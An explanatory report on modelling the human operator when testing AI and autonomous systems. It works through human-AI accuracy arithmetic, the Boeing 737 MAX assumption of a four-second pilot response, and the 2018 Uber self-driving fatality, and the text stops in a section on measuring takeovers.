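# Modelling and testing how people work with AI and autonomous systems

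## Why a test of an AI system needs a model of its operator

Many AI and autonomous systems work alongside an operator, a person who uses the system, supervises it or can override it, such as a pilot, driver, doctor or soldier. An autonomous system chooses its own actions within set limits, whether or not it uses machine learning. Human-autonomy interaction is the exchange of information, control and tasks between such a system and a person. Before these systems enter service, developers do much of their testing on computers with no operator present, so the tests need something to stand in for the operator.

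A hypothetical case shows why the stand-in for the operator matters. A factory buys an AI system that labels photographed machine parts as faulty or sound and is right 95% of the time. An inspector, who is right 90% of the time without help, sees each label and can accept it, ignore it and judge the part afresh, or overrule it. The factory can't work out from the 95% figure how well the two will do together. It also needs to know the share of correct labels that the inspector replaces with wrong ones and the share of wrong labels that the inspector corrects.

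Out of 1,000 parts, the AI labels 950 correctly and 50 wrongly. Suppose the inspector wrongly changes 10% of the correct labels and fixes 20% of the wrong ones. Together they label 950 − 95 + 10 = 865 parts correctly, or 86.5%, which is worse than either the AI or the inspector alone. With the same AI, an inspector who wrongly changes 2% of the correct labels and fixes 60% of the wrong ones brings the total to 950 − 19 + 30 = 961.

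More generally, if *a* is the AI's accuracy, *s* the share of right labels the inspector spoils and *r* the share of wrong labels the inspector repairs, the accuracy of the pair is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*. The pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if *r*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 95% accuracy, *a*/(1 − *a*) is 19, so the inspector must be more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong label as to spoil a right one. At 99% accuracy it is 99, so a person finds it harder to improve on a more accurate AI.

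An inspector who is right 90% of the time unaided can bring the pair's accuracy down to 86.5%, mainly by looking less carefully when a label is already on the screen. Suppose the inspector would have judged 40 of the 50 mislabelled parts correctly when working alone, but gets only 10 of them right after seeing the label. That difference accounts for 30 of the 35 parts lost.

Real people behave like this. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI by a committee of the US National Academies, cites experiments in which wrong advice made people 30–60% more likely to err than no advice at all. The committee attributes this to people starting from the machine's recommendation and looking for information that supports or contradicts it, instead of reaching their own answer and then comparing the two. Engineers commonly multiply the failure rates of two checks, but this works only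 if the checks are independent. Two independent checks that fail 5% and 10% of the time would both fail on 0.5% of cases, or 5 parts in 1,000. In the factory, where the second check starts from the first one's answer, 40 wrong labels get through. The committee also describes a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, in which air traffic controllers performed better on their own than with an imperfect aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft.

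Despite such results, people do better on average with AI help than alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found a standardised difference of 0.64. On average, though, the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Results varied by task. In one of the studies the paper drew on, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%, so the AI would have done better without them. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%. The paper hypothesises, plausibly, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

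The pattern has held up with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. They used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data, and checked only small samples by hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The agreement with the earlier analysis is more persuasive than either figure.

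Removing the person when the AI scores higher is sometimes the right response. But law, ethics or safety often requires a person to stay in charge, and an average laboratory score is weak evidence about the rare cases the person is there to handle.

### Tests and simulations

Test and evaluation means systematically gathering and judging evidence on whether a system works, is safe and suits its users. Defence departments usually divide it into two stages. Developmental testing comes early, when engineers check under controlled conditions whether the system meets its specification. Operational testing comes later, when typical users work with a nearly finished system in conditions close to real service.

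A system can pass an early stage of testing and fail at a later one. The National Academies describe a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The obstacles came from the clinics' surroundings and ways of working, and the researchers found them only by going there.

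Simulation fills much of the gap between the two stages. Military testers sort simulations by which parts are real. In a live simulation, real people use real systems, as in a field exercise with drones and a mock enemy. This comes closest to showing what operators do when they are tired, cold or short of time. It is also expensive, and a dangerous failure may never occur during the exercise. If an AI system fails badly once in 10,000 hours on average, a 500-hour trial has only about a 5% chance of including such a failure. Testers can provoke the failure, but only where nobody will get hurt.

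A virtual simulation puts real people in front of simulated systems, as a flight simulator does. The tester can stage a rare failure on demand, repeat it with fifty pilots, and record where each pilot looked and how long each took to respond. The tester cannot easily reproduce the boredom of routine work after years in the job. Participants arrive for a few hours, know that a crash will kill nobody, and suspect that something is about to go wrong. They may therefore react faster than they would in real work. Live and virtual simulations both allow human-in-the-loop tests, in which a real person works with the system or with a simulation of it.

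In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated too. It can run one mission ten thousand times overnight, with different combinations of weather, failure and staffing. Testers can use these runs to find out which assumptions about the operator matter most, for example by varying a reaction time from one second to ten and seeing whether the outcome changes. The runs cannot supply new facts about people. If a programmer gives the simulated operator a two-second delay, the results show the effects of that delay, but no number of runs can show whether real operators take two seconds.

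The National Academies accept that basic research belongs in simulation and should move towards the real world as its questions become more practical. They object to testbeds (the facilities and software in which researchers run such trials) that leave out real-world uncertainty altogether, because that uncertainty is what most needs study. They ask for modular testbeds, in which researchers can swap a dataset or an algorithm without rebuilding the rest, and want them to stay in use after a system enters service. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams found mostly laboratory work with limited application outside the laboratory.

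### What goes into an operator model

An operator model is any stand-in for a person in an analysis or simulation, from a fixed reaction time to a simulated mind. Anyone who tests the AI alone and uses the result to argue that the system will be safe under supervision is also assuming an operator model. The assumed operator repairs every wrong label and spoils no right one (*r* = 1 and *s* = 0), which few inspectors do.

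A better model has to include both the operator's trust in the system and their reliance on it, because the two can differ. Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of accepting the system's advice or leaving it in control. An inspector who distrusts the AI may still accept every label because the conveyor belt leaves no time to check. Another may trust the AI but ignore it because they trust their own eyes more. In the account that the National Academies take from the researchers Lee and See, trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and task demands then affect whether the person acts on it. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that the person will rely on the system during a shift.

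Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. An inspector with calibrated trust relies on the AI for scratches, where it is reliable, and checks again for hairline cracks, where it is not. The National Academies cite conflicting results on whether calibration improves performance by itself. One reason is that calibration helps little when the person and the machine are good and bad at the same things. If the inspector cannot see hairline cracks either, knowing that the AI misses them does not help the inspector find them. It is also sometimes sensible to rely on the weaker party, because this frees the person for something more important.

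Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited attention and time. Advice from an AI system does not always reduce it, and people take significantly longer to decide when the system offers several options with similar levels of confidence. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator can lose it even when everything is going well, because the machine is doing the work that used to keep the operator informed. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that automation often turns the operator into a supervisor, and that decades of research have found supervising to be a complicated job in itself.

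Human error is an action or omission that departs from what the task required, and human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Suppose an inspection screen shows each part for one second and the inspector passes a cracked one. Most trained inspectors would probably make the same mistake, so retraining this one will not help much. When a competent replacement would do the same thing, the cause is poor design. Helicopter pilots in a study cited by the National Academies tended to follow a single route proposed by an advisory system even when better routes existed. They were more likely to pick the best route when the display showed constraints and several possible paths. A model that gave pilots a fixed rate of poor choices would not have predicted this difference, because the rate depended on the display.

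The last term is validation, which means checking that a model matches the real world closely enough for its intended use. For example, an average decision time of two seconds may be good enough for estimating how many parts a factory can inspect in a day, but useless for estimating how often a cracked part gets through.

Validation also requires suitable measures. The National Academies group the candidates by whether they measure the individual's thinking (such as workload and situation awareness), teamwork (such as communication), or the outcome (such as quality and completion time). For failures, they emphasize the time a person needs to recover control after being out of the loop. Researchers have long studied workload and situation awareness, but new measures of trust and of people's understanding of an AI system have appeared faster than researchers have established which are reliable.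 Two studies that both report "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

### Three uncertainties that feed each other

The National Academies name the person, the environment and the AI's blind spots as three sources of uncertainty in any combination of people and AI. Testers have long dealt with the first two. People behave variably, and the world is confusing, especially in war. Earlier aids such as radar were supposed to reduce this uncertainty. AI based on machine learning may also reduce it, but it adds a new kind because it can fail abruptly on inputs only slightly different from its training data, as when one car's software mistook the moon for a traffic light.

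Testing each source separately and combining the results may not work, because one source can change the effect of another. Suppose a new supplier in the factory example delivers darker metal, and the AI's accuracy on it drops to 80%, so that it mislabels 200 of 1,000 parts. If the inspector still repairs 20% of wrong labels, 160 mistakes get through instead of 40. But there is no good reason to expect the 20% to stay the same. It could fall, because dark metal hides cracks from people too. It could also rise if a run of obvious mistakes made the inspector more careful, though the inspector might then start overruling correct labels as well. Neither a test of the AI on dark metal nor a test of the inspector on ordinary metal would show which of these happens. Finding out requires testing the inspector and the AI together on dark metal, or having a model good enough to predict the result.

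The change can also be gradual. In concept drift, the relationship between a system's inputs and the correct outputs shifts over time, so what the system learned in training slowly stops applying. An inspector who formed habits during the months when the system worked well has no particular reason to notice.

### Why people are hard to simulate

People vary, and an average does not always describe them well. According to the National Academies, when highly reliable automation fails, trust can split into two clusters, one high and one low. Differences in people's general readiness to trust do not explain this split well. A simulated operator with average trust would then resemble almost no one. A modeller also can't simply take a constant from the literature, because findings differ. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from having the AI explain its advice.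 In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over the unaided person when the AI explained its advice, but this analysis was exploratory and cannot establish cause.

People also learn, for better and worse, so *r* and *s* may be quite different in the second year than in the first week. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways in which people and AI combine badly, including a loss of vigilance after repeated exposure to accurate outputs and a failure to step in when the AI meets an unfamiliar case. The first makes the second more likely, because a long run of good performance leaves an operator less prepared to notice an exception. A one-day trial would measure the operator's vigilance before it had time to decline.

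People also adapt to the particular machine they work with. In one experiment cited by the National Academies, an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time the people on its team volunteered less as well, and the team's coordination suffered. Data on how those people behaved in an all-human team would not have predicted this.

Software updates change the AI behaviour that operators have adapted to. Suppose the better of the two factory inspectors, who wrongly changes 2% of correct labels and fixes 60% of wrong ones, has learned which kind of part the AI tends to mislabel. An update raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 97%, but the remaining mistakes are now on a different kind of part. The inspector keeps checking the old kind and fixes only 10% of the wrong labels. The accuracy of the pair falls from 96.1% to 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.10, or about 95.4%, although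 every test of the AI alone would show an improvement. Partly for this reason, the National Academies consider the usual sequence of developmental and then operational testing inadequate for systems with embedded AI. They want tests with users before each software update, particularly when it changes what the user sees or how the system behaves. Frequent updates would therefore require a lot of testing, which is one of the stronger practical arguments for having a decent operator model.

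In 2022 the National Academies found descriptions of what matters in human-AI teams, but none that had progressed to computational models of how a team would perform. They called for models that predict what operators do both in routine conditions and when something fails. Engineers in several fields were already building partial versions for their own purposes, and others have tried to build such models since.

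In judging any of these attempts, it helps to ask how its builders represented the person, what they left out, what extension they or others tried, and whether anyone checked the result against real people. The last question is the easiest to skip, because a simulation produces results just as readily whether or not anyone has checked its model of the operator.

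## The Boeing 737 MAX: a pilot response that was assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have. MCAS was simple automation that followed fixed rules, not AI, but the case is still one of the best-documented examples of an operator model, because investigators published the assumptions about pilots on which Boeing had based its safety assessment.

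### How one sensor moved the tail

A pilot raises or lowers an airliner's nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels on the tail called elevators. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, a larger surface that can also tilt. Pilots tilt it, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. If the stabilizer tilts too far in the direction that lowers the nose, they have to pull hard just to fly level, and eventually the stabilizer can overpower the elevators.

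The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and it added MCAS partly to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, described the original design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It worked as follows:

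1. MCAS became active when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and the reading from an angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold.
2. It then tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the reading was still high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer again five seconds later.

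The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger a nose-down command. If that sensor stuck at a high value, the reading never fell, so step 3 never happened. Each time the pilots corrected the trim, they had about five seconds before the next nose-down command.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA certified the design. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), states that MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. At low airspeed MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, according to AirlineRatings, an aviation news site, so a full movement took a little over nine seconds.

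### The pilot in the safety assessment

A manufacturer seeking certification lists the ways a system could fail and rates the consequences of each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and how closely engineers must analyse the failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The NTSB explains that this meant a failure of remote probability that could make the aircraft harder to control, remove some of its backup systems or add to the crew's workload. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) summarises the findings of Indonesian investigators, who concluded that because the rating was no higher, Boeing did not have to carry out the more rigorous analysis that could have exposed the problems in the design.

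The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had rated other MCAS failures differently, with the loss of the function rated "minor" and one failure condition rated "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, so the system itself had to meet only 1 in 10,000. The panel objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating reliability.

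The "major" rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, which it also used for flight controls on all its other models. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls normally, without a special procedure; that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength; that they would immediately act to relieve the force on the column, for instance by re-trimming; and that they would follow the emergency steps they had memorised in training. For a stabilizer that moves by itself (a "runaway stabilizer"), those steps include setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, then trimming by hand with a wheel.

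An "immediate" pilot response meant one within three or four seconds. FAA guidance often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Indonesian investigators, quoted by the Anchorage Daily News (2019), describe an assessment based on three seconds and 0.81 degrees. In both cases, the pilot was assumed to stop the movement before it was half complete.

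According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each. That follows if the crew responds as assumed and corrects fully every time. But if a pilot releases the switch after reversing only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees that each activation moves the stabilizer, the stabilizer is 1 degree out of position after one activation, 2 degrees after two, and 3 degrees after three, which is more than a single activation would cause with no pilot response.

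### Where the four seconds came from

The one-second and three-second figures were written for test pilots, who deliberately wait before correcting a failure during a test flight to allow for the slower reaction of an ordinary crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers seemed to have turned this instruction into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The panel found no studies to support either figure. The guidance acknowledges that pilots can take longer to recognise some failures, but it lets manufacturers assume one second for any failure and requires them to justify only shorter times.

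The panel traced the three-second figure back to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Automation has since become reliable enough that crews may watch it less closely, and it can also hide a failure for some time. Evidence against the figure was available. In a 2013 NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. FAA studies found delays of many seconds and sometimes many minutes, though they tested private and other non-airline pilots, who are a weaker comparison for an airline crew.

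An investigation by the Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a flight simulator to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and called the condition "catastrophic". "The reaction time was long," one Boeing employee wrote to another that November, in an email cited by Fortune (2020). Boeing included the result in six internal reports over several years, CBS News reported, but neither the FAA nor the airlines heard of it.

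A test pilot in a simulator ought to be a favourable case, and the final version of MCAS could complete its whole 2.5-degree movement within ten seconds. Although one slow response can't establish an average, and Boeing changed MCAS considerably after 2012, the result was a good reason to test the failure on more pilots. Boeing instead assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, which helped to place the failure in the "major" class, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

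### What the simulator trial left out

Boeing put pilots in an engineering simulator to assess the hazard, and this virtual simulation could have tested the assumed response. According to the NTSB, engineers made the stabilizer move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have produced. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning beside them, feel the column getting heavier and see the nose going down, all of which pointed to the stabilizer.

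Boeing's engineers did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor because, Boeing said, the trial was about how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. In a real aircraft, a bad reading from that sensor also affects other instruments. It sets off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. It also brings up the messages IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE, which mean that the left and right airspeed and altitude displays do not match. Neither the trial nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included any of these effects.

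The simulator pilots therefore had one problem with a fairly plain cause. A pilot on a real flight would have had several at once, and the most noticeable suggested a cause other than the stabilizer. A stick shaker suggests that the aircraft is flying too slowly or too steeply. Disagreeing airspeeds call for a different checklist from the one for a runaway stabilizer. Before pilots can do anything in four seconds, they have to decide which problem to deal with first, and the trial did not test that decision.

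Accounts differ on how far the stabilizer moved in these trials. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had assessed MCAS running to its maximum authority, and that they repeated the assessment after Boeing revised the function in March 2016. AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees nor repeated activations. Boeing raised the limit during development, so the accounts may differ because "maximum" meant different amounts at different times. In both accounts, the accompanying alerts were missing from the trials.

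The written analysis had a similar gap. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's aircraft-level analysis of angle-of-attack failures relied on one worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives false readings. That case was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. A single faulty sensor seemed like a milder version of that case, and nobody worked out how it would affect the crew once MCAS was added. The panel also found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version that covered only high speeds, although Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing never singled out MCAS for extra human factors scrutiny, so no human factors test cases existed for it.

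Boeing's engineering simulator also made the assumed pilot response look easier than it would be in flight. Panel members who tried the simulator noticed that its manual trim wheel lacked realistic resistance. In a real aircraft, the wheel gets harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabilizer moves further out of position. A crew that uses the cutout switches before restoring the trim can then restore it only with this wheel.

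### What the two crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The first officer asked an air traffic controller to confirm the altitude. MCAS had not yet activated. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

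The crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. According to the NTSB, more than 20 automatic nose-down commands followed in six minutes. The crew countered each one, though the last few only partly, and the aircraft hit the sea. The pilots did not know about MCAS because Boeing had removed it from the draft operating manual during certification.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker, the disagreements and a general warning light followed. MCAS then moved the stabilizer for nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it stopped, which was roughly 12 seconds after it started and three times the assumed delay. He reversed only part of the movement. MCAS started again five seconds later. He fully countered this second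 command, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

The crew discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them, as the emergency steps require. But the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the end, the flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the electric trim back on. MCAS then moved the stabilizer again, and the aircraft dived.

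These crews differed from the assumed pilot in their actions as well as their speed. The Lion Air crew did re-trim repeatedly, and the Ethiopian crew did use the right switches. Changing the assumed response time from four seconds to twelve would have improved the model, and using a range of times would have improved it further, but neither change would have captured the partial corrections or the order in which the Ethiopian crew took the steps.

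### Should trained crews have managed?

Some people in aviation argued that the pilots should have coped. The existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer stops MCAS even if the pilots have never heard of it. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator and airline pilot, told Fortune (2018) that he would want to know why one crew could cope and the next could not. Indonesian investigators later faulted both the design and the pilots.

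The earlier flight supports Boeing's assumptions less than it appears to. That crew went through several automatic nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to cutout, moved them back to normal, and left them in cutout only after the problem returned. The crew also had help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, who told the captain that the aircraft was diving. According to the NTSB, the pilots' responses on this flight and the two accident flights differed from one another and from those Boeing had assumed. The earlier crew showed that pilots could save the aircraft, but did not show that pilots would reliably do so within seconds.

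Telling pilots more about the procedure did not prevent a second crash. Nine days after the first, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew seems to have set the switches to cutout but then, barely able to hold the aircraft level, switched them back. The instruction was hard to follow for a crew that started it late, with the aircraft already out of trim, though a defender of the original assumptions can point out that the crew departed from it.

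A safety assessment is meant to find out whether the aircraft remains safe when something goes wrong, including when people make mistakes under pressure. FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume a correct response partly on condition that they have designed the warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing could hardly meet that condition without studying the warnings together. The NTSB compares the crashes with that of Air France flight 447, an Airbus that fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after a series of failure messages had left its crew unable to work out what was wrong. An FAA team had described the same difficulty in 1996. The NTSB's 2019 report examined the gap between the pilots' actions and the assumptions made about them. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, stressed that the report did not analyse the actions themselves.

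*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House committee's staff, notes that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had complied with the regulations. This may well be true, which makes the case more worrying, because the assumptions about how pilots would respond came largely from official guidance. Another manufacturer could have followed the same rules to the same result.

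### What the reviewers asked for

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure wherever the company had assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to change the design, procedures or training to limit the harm if they respond differently. It wanted makers of other US-certified airliners to do the same. It also asked the FAA to develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots, and then to revise its rules so that manufacturers have to use them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods had probably appeared since, but found that certification still did not require them.

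The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA base recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that include the effect of surprise. Manufacturers would have to provide a validated time for recognizing and reacting to each failure, with every accompanying alert present, and test pilots would wait that long before correcting it. The review also recommended testing cases in which the pilot does not respond as the designers assumed, for example by failing to trim out the error. Such a test would have exposed the weakness in Boeing's reasoning about repeated activations, even if nobody knew how often pilots trim incompletely.

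It is up to the FAA to turn these recommendations into requirements. Much of the remedy for the MAX itself involved changing the aircraft. In its review before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as its first safety issue and the way MCAS reset itself and issued repeated commands as its second. Fixing those two faults makes the aircraft depend less on a fast pilot response, but it does not show how fast pilots respond. The NTSB was concerned that manufacturers had used similar assumptions in the safety assessments of other airliners, where no accident has yet tested them.

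## Automated driving: the supervisor who must take over

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a failure within about four seconds. When Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads, it similarly assumed that the person in the driver's seat would be watching and would take over if the software failed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator had spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down.

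### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video from a camera that faced the operator. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
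|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
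| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

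The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not included jaywalking among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian.

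The software could brake at up to about 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency.

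The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, and investigators calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. They seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop from the time remaining. That would underestimate the time available to brake, because a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed. At 44 mph and the 0.92 g that police measured for the car on this road, it needs about 21 metres to stop, so it could have travelled the other 53 metres, for about 2.7 seconds, before braking.

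The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds.

### How Uber supervised its operators

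Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule; Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. If she glanced down as often on earlier trips as on her last one, about every eight seconds, a few minutes of video would have revealed the problem. Her disciplinary record was clean, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

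About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Until then, one person had watched the road from the driver's seat while another sat alongside and logged events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet to simplify the logging and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had also helped watch the road and keep the driver attentive. Now the operator had to look away from the road to log events.

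The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and reported the lapse to a supervisor.

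### Why a good record makes people look away

The operator had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. On her first lap that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. Each time an operator looks away from the road and nothing happens, looking away again seems safer.

Suppose a self-driving car needs its operator to take over once every ten minutes. An operator who looks away will soon learn that doing so is dangerous. If the car needs a takeover only once every 1,000 hours, an operator who spends 20 hours a week in it will wait almost a year, on average, for the first one. The second car is 6,000 times as reliable, but its operator gets hardly any practice at taking over or warning that looking away is dangerous.

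Psychologists call the result automation complacency, in which a person monitors an automated system poorly, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation and shipping, including research in which people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare. The effect is weaker in simple tasks.

It is hard to tell how much of this applies to the operator in this case. She put her phone in the console before the car left the garage, and the show was already streaming when she reached the public road. That looks more like a decision than a lapse. The NTSB describes her behaviour both as deliberate and as typical of complacency. Both could be right if months of uneventful driving had made the decision feel safe, but only footage from her earlier shifts could show whether her attention had declined.

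Software-only simulation could not have shown this decline. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk to see what its safety system would have done. With ideal sensors and no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Both simulations were reasonable tests of the machine, but neither included an operator whose attention could wander. Adding an operator with a fixed two-second reaction time would not have helped much, because that operator would be as alert on the 50,000th lap as on the first.

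A simulation that leaves out the decline in attention also overstates the benefit of improving the software. Suppose the software needs the operator to take over in an emergency once in 1,000 hours, and the operator misses 5% of those emergencies. That leaves one missed emergency in 20,000 hours. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable, a simulation with the same operator predicts one in 200,000 hours. But if the operator, now with even less to do, misses 30%, the true figure is one in about 33,000 hours, which is roughly a 1.7-fold improvement instead of a tenfold one.

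### How researchers measure a takeover

Under European Union rules on driver assistance, published in the EUR-Lex legal database, assistance systems support a driver who remains responsible, while an automated driving system may let the driver disengage. Uber's operator had an awkward combination of the two, because the software did all the driving but she still had to supervise it.

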